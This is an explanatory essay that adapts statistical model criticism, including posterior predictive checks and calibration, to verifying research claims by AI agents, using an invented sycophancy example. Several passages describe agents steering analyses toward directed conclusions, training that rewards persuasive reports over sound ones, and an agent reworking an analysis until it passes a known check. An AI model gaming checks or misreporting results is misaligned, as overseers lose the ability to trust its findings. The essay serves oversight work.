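# Statistical model criticism as a template for verifying AI-generated research claims

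## What model criticism is and why research by AI agents needs it

Model criticism is the part of statistics concerned with finding how a model fails to match the data it should describe. A statistician works out what data the model would produce if it were right, compares them with the real data, and treats any systematic difference as a clue to what is wrong with the model. People can check research reports written by AI systems in the same way. These systems now run experiments and write up findings faster than people can check them, and some of the findings concern whether other AI systems are safe. An overseer, the person or organisation that must decide whether to believe a finding, needs an orderly way to look for faults in the work when they cannot redo all of it.

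### Models, fitting and criticism

A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how data arose, exact enough that a computer could generate imitation data from it. Most models contain parameters, which are numbers whose values nobody knows in advance. Fitting the model, also called estimation, means using the data to find which values are plausible.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an example from American elections. Their first model of how people vote was

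Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹(a_s + b·x)

Here x is the voter's income on a five-step scale, a_s measures how Republican state s leans, and b is the effect of income, which the model assumes is the same in every state. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the model to survey responses to estimate b and each a_s, then plotted the responses in each state against the fitted curves. The curves did not match the responses, because income mattered more in some states than in others. When the researchers let b vary by state, they found that the voting gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

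A bigger survey alone would have given a more precise estimate of b without showing that a single b was the wrong thing to estimate. Gelman and Shalizi take it for granted that every model in social science is false, so the aim was to learn how this one failed, and the pattern of failure turned out to be the interesting result.

### Box, Rubin and Gelman

George Box separated estimation from criticism in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He used Bayesian models, which include a prior: a statement of which parameter values are plausible before the data come in. Write y for the data, θ for the parameters and A for all the assumptions, the prior among them. The model then splits into two factors:

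p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A)

The first factor on the right is the posterior, which is used for estimation because it contains everything that the data and the assumptions together imply about the parameters. The second is the predictive distribution, the probability that the model assigned to each possible dataset before any data were collected. Criticism uses the predictive distribution and cannot use the posterior instead, because the posterior assumes that A is true.

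Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, works through an example with ten trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The prior puts the success rate near 0.2, with about the weight of 20 earlier trials. Under this model, three successes would not be unusual, but the chance of a result at least as improbable as eight successes is 0.0013. Bayes' theorem still gives a posterior for the eight successes. It is centred on a rate of 0.4, which neither the prior (0.2) nor the data (0.8) supports, and calculating it does not reveal the conflict between the two.

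The number of successes in Box's example is a test statistic, a number computed from data to measure one feature that a model may get wrong. Its reference distribution is the distribution of values it would take if the model were right. The p-value, here 0.0013, is the share of the reference distribution at least as extreme as the observed value.

Box also explained why comparing a model with alternatives is no substitute for criticising it. Suppose that the data give three candidate models probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. There may be a fourth model that nobody has thought of, a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including it would reduce the third model's probability to just under 0.001. Checking the third model on its own could expose its poor fit to the data and might suggest the fourth.

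Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, drew the imitation data from the model after fitting it, whereas Box had drawn them from the model before fitting. Rubin's imitation data therefore show what a repeat of the same study would probably look like. Blei (2011), in the lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, credits Rubin with devising the posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model.

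Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended the method to measures of misfit that depend on the unknown parameters, so it could be used on complicated models with no standard test. One of their examples was a model of a brain scan built from counts in 22,464 detector bins. The model's total misfit was about 30,000, and anything above roughly 23,000 was grounds for rejection. They rejected the model without having a replacement, arguing that a shopper may likewise refuse a defective product even when it is the only one on sale.

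In a comment printed with the paper, David Draper objected that nobody chooses a test statistic without some alternative in mind, and that a p-value cannot settle whether a model is good enough, because that depends on the model's intended use. Both points seem right, and both matter to an overseer. A check finds the kind of fault that somebody suspected, and how bad a fault is depends on the decision that rests on the finding. Blei, in his notes, responds to the complaint that these checks cannot support hard decisions, such as a rocket launch or the approval of a drug, by saying not to use them for that.

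### Why research by agents needs it

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research project, such as running experiments and writing the report. An overseer checks the report's claims. A claim is one statement that could turn out to be false, whether it is a number, a comparison or an explanation.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents can now produce publishable claims faster than science can verify them. An agent writing software can correct its work by running tests that the program passes or fails, but an agent analysing a fixed dataset has no comparable check. It can keep changing which people it includes, which variables it adjusts for and which test it runs, and each change adds another defensible explanation of the data.

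To show how much room this leaves, Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both found what they were told to find. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points for every 1 nmol/L (p = 0.855).

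The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the first agent's scale, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. Because the agents were told to reach these answers, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent without such instructions would drift towards one of them. It does show that a reader who saw only one of the reports would have had no reason to suspect the other was possible.

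Every research project by an agent leaves behind artifacts that can help someone check it: code, data, settings, random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), logs and result files. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers that agents' papers attach to the wrong run, points out that in conventional publishing outsiders cannot see a run's outputs. Older tools could therefore test only whether a paper's numbers were consistent with one another, whereas an agent's overseer may have the whole record.

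Outsiders usually have less information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### The template

Carried over to research claims, the statistician's routine has five steps.

| Step | For a fitted model | For a research claim |
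|---|---|---|
| State what it implies | The assumptions define the data to expect | Write the claim so that it could be false, and list what else must be true if it holds |
| Choose a feature that could contradict it | A test statistic, such as the largest value | A number from the artifacts or from a new run |
| Work out how that feature would look if it held | Simulate many datasets from the model | Calculate, simulate or rerun, under assumptions that somebody has to supply |
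| Compare | Find where the real value falls among the simulated ones | Find where the reported or new value falls |
| Revise or reject | Change the model where it misfits | Correct, narrow or withdraw the claim |

*Position* (2026), a paper about AI scientists that defend general claims even when their own data contradict them, proposes a procedure of this form. In the episodes it describes, an agent chose a measurable quantity to distinguish classes of physical system and gave a physical explanation of why the quantity worked. The checker turns that explanation into a prediction of "higher" or "lower" for neighbouring conditions that the agent did not use to choose the quantity. Existing data or one more simulation then show whether the prediction holds. If it fails, a human reviews the claim before anyone relies on it.

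This check caught four of the seven episodes in which the agent's explanation was wrong, and a second check, which recomputed a result, caught the other three. These counts don't give a detection rate, because the checks were designed afterwards with these episodes in view. The procedure is also one-sided, since a failed prediction counts against the explanation, while a successful one shows only that the explanation held at one more point.

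Passing a check supports a model only to the extent that the check would probably have caught an error if there had been one. Gelman and Shalizi borrow this idea, known as severity, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. An overseer can ask how likely a check is to catch an error before running it, and a check that nearly every false claim would pass is hardly worth the computing time.

### Where the analogy is weak

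Anyone can simulate data from a fitted model to get a reference distribution for checking it, but a research paper has no such built-in distribution. The claim "This training method makes the model more honest" implies no particular spread of scores until somebody adds assumptions about how the test questions were chosen and how much scores vary between training runs. If a check then fails, the fault may lie in those assumptions, so the overseer has to defend them as carefully as the agent has to defend the claim.

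The analogy is exact only where the agent's finding is itself a statistical model. *auto-psych* (2026) describes an automated research loop in psychology that produces such models. One agent in the loop criticises the current model of how people behave. It is told to commit to its test statistics before it sees any results, and a program then compares the real responses with responses simulated from the fitted model. But the program flags every statistic whose p-value falls below a threshold, without correcting for how many statistics the critic tried, so a critic that tries more of them is more likely to flag a sound model.

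The other weakness is that an agent's training may make its errors harder to detect. A regression misfits wherever its assumptions are wrong, and nobody has deliberately made the misfit hard to see. An agent's developers, however, may have trained it to produce reports that look convincing. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes one such system, *CycleResearcher*, in which one model learns to imitate human reviewers' scores, and its scores become the reward for a second model that writes manuscripts. Such training favours whatever raises the score, and more persuasive writing can raise it as much as better research. This is not evidence that any given agent conceals its mistakes, but an overseer cannot assume that the mistakes fall at random, because those that survive training will tend to be the ones the reviewer missed. An agent that knows the check in advance can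 also rework its analysis until the analysis passes, which a fitted model cannot do.

### An example claim

An invented example illustrates the checks. A research agent reports that a new method of fine-tuning, or giving extra training to an existing model, reduced the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The model gave sycophantic answers to 40% of 200 test prompts before the training and 30% afterwards. The prompts come from 20 templates, 10 from each. The result comes from one training run, and the log shows that this method was the best of 20 the agent had tried.

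The simplest test treats the two percentages as independent measurements, each on 200 unrelated prompts. It needs a standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate would move if someone repeated the study with fresh samples. For a difference between two proportions this is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points. The observed drop of 10 points is 2.1 standard errors (statisticians call this ratio z). If the method had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would turn up about 3.5% of the time. That is below the customary threshold of 5%, so the agent calls its result statistically significant.

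The agent's test is itself a piece of model criticism. It criticises a model in which the method does nothing, and its reference distribution is the spread of differences that chance variation in the prompts alone would produce. But that model also assumes that the 200 prompts are unrelated, although they come in families of ten, and that the two percentages come from separate sets of prompts, although both come from the same set. It assumes that a second training run with a different random seed would have scored the same, and that the agent tried one method and reported what it found. A p-value of 0.035 is evidence against the combination of all these assumptions, and "the method does nothing" is only one of them. The agent's log already shows that the assumption about trying one method and reporting the result is false.

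## Testing a model against the data it says it explains

An overseer can use a posterior predictive check to test the agent's assumption that its 200 prompts are unrelated. This requires no new experiment, because the result file records which of the 20 templates each answer came from.

### The check step by step

After the training, 60 of the 200 answers were sycophantic. The agent's significance test relies on a simple statistical model, the independence model, in which every answer has the same probability θ of being sycophantic, whatever the other answers were.

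1. Fit the model. If every θ between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, 60 sycophantic answers out of 200 give a posterior centred on 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.
2. Draw one value of θ from the posterior, for instance 0.32.
3. Simulate a dataset with that value: 20 groups of 10 answers, each sycophantic with probability 0.32. Statisticians call this replicated data, though nobody has repeated the study.
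4. Compute the test statistic on the simulated dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The results form the reference distribution.
6. Compute the same statistic on the real answers, and find the share of simulated datasets whose value is at least as large.

Step 2 uses a new θ each time because nobody knows θ exactly. If every simulated dataset used 0.30, the reference distribution would be too narrow.

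The share in step 6 is the posterior predictive p-value. The lecture slides *Model checking* give the formula:

p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫∫ I[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y)] p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dy_rep dθ

Here y is the real data, y_rep is a simulated dataset of the same size, and T is the test statistic. The vertical bar means "given". So p(θ | y) is the posterior from step 1, and p(y_rep | θ) is the probability of a particular simulated dataset for a given θ. The indicator I equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The two integrals average the indicator over every possible simulated dataset and every value of θ. In practice a computer replaces them with a count over S simulated datasets:

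p ≈ (number of simulated datasets with T(y_rep) ≥ T(y)) / S

The m-value, which ranks a reported result among other acceptable analyses of the same data, has the same form.

### Clustering in the example claim

If the independence model is right, the number of sycophantic answers per template follows a binomial distribution with 10 trials and a success rate of about 0.3. Its variance is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Suppose that the 20 counts in the agent's result file, in order of size, are

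0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8

They add up to 60, as they should, but their variance is 6.3. The table compares three possible test statistics, with approximate figures for the simulated datasets.

| Test statistic | Real answers | Middle 95% of simulated datasets | Posterior predictive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of sycophantic answers | 60 | 43 to 78 | 0.5 |
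| Largest count for any template | 8 | 4 to 8 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the 20 counts | 6.3 | 1.0 to 3.6 | 0.00001 |

The total passes, and it would have passed whatever the agent had found, because fitting the model means choosing values of θ that reproduce the overall rate. The simulated totals are therefore always centred close to the real one, and the p-value would still have been near one half if the rate had been 10% or 60%. The variance between templates can fail the check, because the independence model has no parameter that could adjust to it. Only about one simulated dataset in 100,000 has a variance as large as the real one.

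The variance of the counts is three times what the model allows, so the model's estimate of the variance of the overall rate is also about three times too small. If the answers from before the training cluster equally strongly, the standard error of the difference grows by the square root of 3, from 4.7 to about 8.2 percentage points. The 10-point drop behind the agent's claim is then 1.2 standard errors instead of 2.1, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. For this purpose, the 200 prompts give about as much information as 67 unrelated ones.

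That doesn't make the claim false. The calculation still treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of templates, but a template that provokes sycophancy before the training probably does so afterwards too. If the correlation between a template's two counts were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points and z would be 1.7. With a correlation of 0.8, z would be 2.7, stronger evidence than the agent reported. The overseer should ask for the 20 before-and-after differences, one per template, and base the standard error on how much they vary.

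The check doesn't identify the cause of the extra variance either, so someone has to look for it in the files. Some templates may invite more flattery than others, or the agent may have filled some templates with near-copies of one prompt, or graded different templates with different versions of its grading instructions.

### Choosing a test statistic

A good test statistic measures something that the fitting did not already match. Ideally it is ancillary, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the model's parameters. Few statistics are exactly ancillary, and *Model checking* recommends those that come close. Which statistics come close depends on the model. The variance showed that the independence model did not fit, but it is a poor choice for checking a normal distribution, which has a variance parameter that fitting already matches to the data.

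The slides illustrate this with Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the time light took to travel 7,422 metres, from his laboratory to the Washington Monument and back. A normal distribution fitted to the 66 measurements reproduces their variance but not their minimum, which lies far below the smallest value in the simulated datasets.

*Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the documentation for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, gives an example similar to the clustered prompts. It fits a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, to data with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. A Poisson distribution with that mean must have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The p-value for the mean was 0.49, but the p-value for the standard deviation was zero because no simulated dataset was as spread out as the real one. The result also suggests using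 a model with an extra parameter for the spread.

*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines using posterior predictive checks to set a learning rate, which here means the weight given to the data relative to the prior. For some normal models, the check's p-value was the same whatever the data were, even when the data came from a distribution with much heavier tails, so this method would give the same learning rate for any dataset. In the simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a method that tested predictions on data kept out of the fitting.

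An overseer can choose a statistic by asking which fault would overturn the conclusion. For the example claim, that fault is clustering, so the statistic should compare templates. If the agent might have changed its grading instructions during the run, the difference between early and late answers would be more useful. If the grader might be marking answers as flattering because they are long, the overseer could check the sycophancy rate among the longest answers. A person or a language model can propose such statistics, but somebody should write them down before seeing the results.

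### Why statisticians often prefer graphs

An overseer can learn from a p-value of 0.00001 that the variance is too large, but not where the excess comes from. A plot of the 20 counts against the simulated ones would show that three templates produced seven or more sycophantic answers, while the independence model predicts about 0.2 such templates on average. The overseer can then read those three templates.

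Graphs can also mislead, and the choice of graph matters as much as the choice of statistic. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that bar charts are "almost always useless" for checking models of yes/no data. Even a model with a single parameter reproduces the overall proportion, which is also why the total passed in the example.

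Säilynoja and colleagues give an example using data on whether traps in city apartments caught any cockroaches. One model gave every apartment the same probability, and another used information about the apartments. Both matched the data on a bar chart. Calibration plots, which compare predicted probabilities with how often the event happened, showed that the simpler model did not distinguish between apartments, and that when the other model predicted no cockroaches, it gave that outcome too low a probability. These plots often group the predictions into bins, and the choice of bins can greatly change the plot, so the researchers recommend a version that needs no bins.

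Another of their examples is closer to an overseer's problem. They compared two models of ratings on an ordered scale, one of which contained a programming mistake. The bar charts looked fine for both models, but the calibration plots revealed the faulty one.

For continuous measurements, they warn against the smooth density curves that most software draws by default. Smoothing can hide a sharp limit or repeated values. Values can repeat because a program replaced every missing result with zero, a mistake a research agent could easily make. They suggest counting repeated values before drawing anything, and they prefer a plot of 100 dots, each representing one percent of the data.

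P-values still have one practical advantage, as Stan's documentation points out: a program can compute them for many models. An overseer with hundreds of reports could use them to decide which plots a person should look at. To guard against seeing patterns in noise, that person can try to pick out the real data from a shuffled set that also includes about eight simulated datasets. If the real data are easy to pick out, the model has a problem.

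### Using the data twice

The check compares the real data with datasets simulated from a model already fitted to the real data. Fitting adapts the model to the peculiarities of the real data, so the simulated datasets share some of them, and the real data look less surprising than they should.

With an ordinary significance test, a correct model gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05. Statisticians call such a test calibrated. Posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around one half instead, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) explains in its review of the problem. Values near zero are therefore too rare, both for correct models and for many faulty ones.

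The size of the effect depends on the statistic. It is total for the overall rate in the example and slight for the variance between templates, which hardly depends on θ. These p-values can also be too small, but Meng proved in 1994 that a correct model gives a value below any threshold α at most 2α of the time. An overseer can therefore take a tiny p-value seriously, while a middling one may mean only that the fitting had already matched the statistic.

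Revising the model after a failed check uses the data again. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends this, acknowledges the danger, and advises keeping each extension modest and centred on the previous model. An agent that can revise its model a hundred times in an afternoon has many more chances to fit its model to the checks than the human analysts the advice was meant for.

**Prior predictive checks.** One remedy is to simulate from the model before fitting it, as Box did, so that the simulated datasets don't depend on the data. Stan's documentation applies this to a model of football scores whose prior was meant to be neutral. Of the first 20 simulated matches, 19 ended with a margin of more than 100 goals, and some with more than 20,000. This prior is clearly absurd, even without real results for comparison. But the check is less informative when the prior is vague. If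 the prior for θ allows any rate from 0 to 1, almost no overall rate will look surprising.

**Split data.** The overseer can fit the model to one part of the data, y_in, and test it on the rest, y_out. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, write the p-value as

p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_out) | y_in)

*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) describes this version as calibrated under standard conditions. In the example, the overseer could fit the independence model to 10 templates and predict the total for the other 10. With clustering this strong, even the total would fall outside the middle 95% of predictions about a quarter of the time, whereas the ordinary check on the total would practically never fail. The split has to be by template, because if every template contributed five prompts to each half, the halves would resemble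 each other more closely than independent data would, and the clustering would stay hidden. Splitting also leaves less data for fitting, which can make faults harder to detect.

**Cross-validation.** Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others, so each fit uses almost all the data. For each observation, the overseer records the probability that the model gave to a value no larger than the real one. If the model is right, these probabilities should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Tesso and Vehtari show that the probabilities are not independent, because each observation helps to predict all the others. Standard tests for evenness don't account for this dependence and reject too seldom, especially when the model is complex for the amount of data. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that account for it.

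Another approach, recalibration, keeps the original p-value and works out how often a correct model would produce one at least as small. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026), which Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk wrote in 2005, does this by double simulation, which means generating many datasets from the prior and the model, running the whole check on each, and finding where the real p-value ranks among the results. With 1,000 datasets and 1,000 simulations for each, this takes a million simulations. Recalibration corrects the rate of false alarms, but Tesso and Vehtari cite work showing that it doesn't necessarily make the check better at finding faults. In the experiments they describe, checks using split data did better than recalibrated checks.

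*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) treats a model as a procedure that turns random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, into data. The check works backwards from the data to the random numbers. Under the independence model, each answer gets a random number u and is sycophantic if u is below θ. To reverse this, the overseer draws one θ from the posterior, then gives each sycophantic answer a random u below θ and each of the others a random u above it. If the model is right, the 200 values of u are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the same holds for a dataset of any size.

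In the example they would not be. With θ at 0.30, the template with eight sycophantic answers would have an average u of about 0.25, and the three templates with none would average 0.65, when all should be near 0.5. Because these p-values are calibrated, an analyst who revises a model repeatedly can divide a total false-alarm rate of, say, 5% among the successive checks. That makes the method attractive for work by agents. The analyst still has to think of comparing templates, because a test of whether all 200 values together are evenly spread could miss the clustering.

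### The dispute between Gelman and Greenland

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, defends the uncalibrated p-value with a model of a single measurement y. The measurement has a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean θ, and the prior for θ is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. If y is 500, the posterior for θ is centred on 499.95, the simulated measurements fall around 500, and the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. To get a p-value of 0.025, y would have to exceed 28,000. The recalibrated p-value for y = 500 is 0.0000003.

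Gelman prefers 0.486. He agrees that the prior was badly wrong, but it had almost no influence on the conclusion. Changing its standard deviation to anything between 50 and 5,000 leaves the posterior practically the same. He wants to know whether the fitted model predicts this aspect of the data, and it does, so a warning would be a distraction.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland drew the opposite lesson in an email exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. A value of 500 would make Greenland suspect a recording error of orders of magnitude, or fraud. He argues that the posterior is fine only if the measurement is sound, and that the posterior predictive check hides evidence that the measurement may be wrong. He also wants to know how often a test rejects a correct model and how often it catches a false one, and posterior predictive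 p-values guarantee neither rate. He compares them to a classifier tested on its own training data.

Gelman replied that he has no use for a test that rejects true models 5% of the time, because he knows all his models are false. He reads the p-value directly as a probability. To him, a value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, a repeat of the study has a 40% chance of giving a larger result. Gelman and Greenland also disagreed about whether the method uses the data twice. Greenland pointed out that y appears on both sides of the bar in Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y), and Gelman answered that by this standard y² also uses the data twice.

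Greenland finally proposed that analysts should always report a prior or recalibrated check next to the posterior one. Gelman liked the idea but would not make it a rule, because the right check depends on what kind of repeat the analyst cares about. In the sycophancy example, a repeat could mean new prompts from the same 20 templates or 20 new templates. A model that gives each template its own rate might predict results well for new prompts from the same templates but badly for new templates. The standard error of 8.2 points is for new templates, so it is the right one to use if the agent claims to have reduced sycophancy in general.

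For an overseer, Greenland's argument about y = 500 is the stronger one. Gelman was checking models he had built himself, with data he had reason to trust. Someone reading an agent's report has to consider that the data file may be wrong, and a prior check takes very little work. Gelman's paper also contains a case where the uncalibrated check fails badly. Out of 1,000 data points, 990 are missing, and the analyst fills them in from the model before testing whether the full set is skewed. The model almost always passes, however skewed the 10 real values are, because it generated 99% of the values being tested. If an agent filled gaps in its results with predicted scores, the check would be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

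### Severe tests and attempted refutation

Gelman and Shalizi describe model checking as attempted refutation. A scientist deduces from a hypothesis what the data should look like, then looks for contradictory data, which would count against the hypothesis. Agreement with the data never establishes that the hypothesis is true. Gelman and Shalizi regard their checks as "error probes" in Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning procedures for finding out whether a particular error is present. One contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) finds this intriguing because neither Mayo nor Shalizi has much sympathy for Bayesian statistics.

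A check's severity depends on its chance of catching the error. Checking the total number of sycophantic answers has practically no chance of catching clustering, so passing that check is no evidence against clustering. The variance check, with a threshold of 5%, would catch clustering as strong as in the example about 95% of the time.

The check is much less likely to detect milder clustering. If the true variance were 1.5 times what the independence model predicts, the check would detect the discrepancy only about 40% of the time. Clustering of that size would raise the standard error to 5.8 points and lower z from 2.1 to 1.7, so the agent's result would no longer reach the customary threshold for significance. With only 20 templates, even a pass on the right statistic would not have justified the agent's standard error. It is safer to calculate the standard error from the differences between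 templates whether or not the check fails.

Severity also bears on the calibration dispute, because judging how severe a check is requires knowing how often it fails under different conditions. An uncalibrated p-value does not supply that information, but the overseer can get it by simulating data with a known amount of clustering, running the check on them, and counting the failures.

Several incompatible models can pass the same check. Moran and colleagues generated points from three clusters and fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters. All four passed a check on held-out data. The models with too few clusters fitted wider ones to cover the points, and the four-cluster model split one of the real clusters in two. An agent could accurately report that the four-cluster model passed its predictive check and still be wrong that the data has four clusters. Moran and colleagues suggest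 testing whether data simulated from a simpler model can also pass the check designed for the more complex one. Data from the three-cluster model passed the four-cluster model's check, so the fourth cluster was unnecessary.

A failed check needs interpreting too. Gelman and Shalizi point out that, with enough data, an analyst could reject any model now in use in social science. With 20,000 prompts instead of 200, the variance check would fail even if the clustering were too slight to matter. The importance of a failure depends on how much the conclusion changes when the model is repaired. In the example, the repair reduced z from 2.1 to 1.2.

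Sometimes a check finds a pattern, but there isn't enough data to tell whether it is real. In a later version of their election model, Gelman and Shalizi noticed that New York voters in the second-lowest income group seemed to support John McCain much more than voters in the neighboring income groups did. The pattern was in the raw survey responses, and the model had only partly smoothed it out. It could have been real or an accident of that sample. They concluded that they might have learned all they could from this dataset, and that the next step would be to look at other surveys.

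## Stating the claims and trying the analysis on data with a known answer

A predictive check tests one claim, but a research report contains many. The report on sycophancy might summarize its finding as "By teaching models to check what users say, our method cuts sycophancy from 40% to 30%." That sentence contains at least four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. Before running any checks, an overseer should separate the claims and write beside each one what result would count against it and where to look for that result.

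| Kind of claim | In the example | What would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | After the training, 30% of the 200 answers were sycophantic | A recount gives another figure, or a person rereading the answers disagrees with the grader | Result file, grading instructions |
| Comparison | The rate is lower after the training than before | The 20 differences, one per template, scatter around zero, or a second training run shows no drop | Both result files, a run with a new seed |
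| Causal explanation | The rate fell because the model now checks what users say | The trained model also contradicts users who are right, or training on unrelated text lowers the rate as much | New runs |
| Generalisation | The method works on models and prompts in general | The drop disappears on new templates or another model | New runs |

Readers can easily miss the causal explanation because it takes up only half a clause. A model that had just become more disagreeable would also score lower on sycophancy, and we can't tell the difference from the 200 prompts if the user is wrong in all of them.

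Errors also carry over from one kind of claim to the next. *DISCERN* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, separates preparing the data, analysing them and drawing hypotheses from the analysis. Bad data can make the results of a correct analysis wrong, and an interpretation can be unsupported even when the analysis is sound. It makes sense to check the numbers first, to avoid testing explanations of a miscounted result.

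The list of claims can get long. To test an auditing agent, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) extracted 50 claims from the work of each of three research agents. An overseer with less time can start with the claims that the decision depends on.

Fa and Culjak want the research agent to do part of this work by accompanying every claim with its best attempt to refute that claim. Researchers under pressure to publish seldom had time for this. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce a refutation just as easily, so omitting one is harder to excuse.

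### What Bayesian workflow adds

*Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes everything an analyst does around fitting a model: building it, trying it on simulated data, checking it against real data, revising it and comparing it with other models.

Prior predictive checks, which caught the absurd prior for football scores, can also catch problems that build up gradually. Gelman and colleagues ran one on a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, giving every predictor the same mild-looking prior. With two predictors, the share of yes outcomes varied widely across the simulated datasets, but with 15, the datasets tended to be almost all yes or almost all no. An agent that keeps adding predictors with a default prior can end up with such a model even if no single choice looks wrong.

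Fake-data simulation goes further, because the analyst knows the right answer. The analyst chooses values for the parameters, simulates a dataset of the same size and structure as the real one, runs the analysis on it and compares the estimates with the chosen values.

In one example, Gelman and colleagues invented a class of 500 students and a teaching programme that added exactly 10 points to a student's final exam score. With random assignment, participants averaged 10.7 points higher than the other students, with a standard error of 1.8. When weaker students were more likely to take part, participants averaged 13.8 points lower, so the helpful programme looked harmful. Adjusting for the midterm score with a linear regression brought the estimate back to 9.7. But when the researchers made the relation between the two exam scores curved, the same adjustment gave 7.3 with a standard error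 of 0.9, which is three standard errors below the true effect.

Simulating from one model and fitting another, as in that last case, is especially useful to an overseer because the assumptions behind an agent's analysis are never exactly right. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, concedes that such simulations can be hard to construct, since the analyst has to specify the whole process that generates the data. For the sycophancy result, the analyst would have to decide how much templates differ, how often the grader errs and how much training runs vary, even if the agent's report mentions none of these.

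Fake data can also show that an analysis worked by luck. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, reanalysed an experiment that gave a toxin to 20 rats, five at each of four doses. From the lowest dose to the highest, 0, 1, 3 and 5 rats died, and a logistic curve with a slope of 10.5 fitted these results well. When Gelman and colleagues simulated new experiments from that curve, one produced 0, 0, 3 and 5 deaths, and its estimated slope was about 95,000. Only one dose in that simulation had both deaths and survivors, so the data put no upper limit on the slope. The original estimate had depended on the single death at the second-lowest dose. To fix this, they added a prior that made extreme slopes implausible.

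The workflow also produces abandoned models. Some contain programming errors, others fit badly, and only a few are worth reporting. *Bayesian Workflow* treats the failures as unavoidable steps towards a useful model, so an overseer should expect them in an agent's log. If the log of a difficult project contains only one analysis and no failures, it is probably incomplete.

### Simulation-based calibration

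One simulated dataset is a weak test of an analysis program. A correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, point out that a faulty program can also look better than a correct one. If somebody mistakenly enters variances ten times too large, the program's intervals become so wide that they nearly always contain the truth. Their method uses many simulated datasets:

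1. Draw a "true" value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the model, using θ*.
3. Fit the model to y, and draw L values of θ from the posterior that the program computes.
4. Count how many of the L values are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, all the ranks are equally likely. The reason is that the joint probability of a parameter value and a dataset, which Box split into the two factors on the right, can also be split as on the left:

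p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

Steps 1 and 2 follow the left side by drawing a parameter value and then data. The right side describes drawing the data first and then a parameter value from the posterior for those data. Both orders produce any given pair with the same probability, so for any given dataset, θ* is a random draw from the correct posterior. If the program is correct, the L values from step 3 are independent draws from that same posterior. θ* is then equally likely to have any rank among them, from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(L + 1).

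The shape of the histogram helps identify an error. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, θ* falls outside them too often, and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks form a hump in the middle. If the program's estimates are too low, θ* tends to lie above them, and high ranks are too common. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations for each bar, so a histogram with 20 bars takes 400 fits.

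This method tests the computation but cannot show whether the model is true, because the simulated data come from the model itself. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) also separates verifying a model on simulated data from checking it against the observed data.

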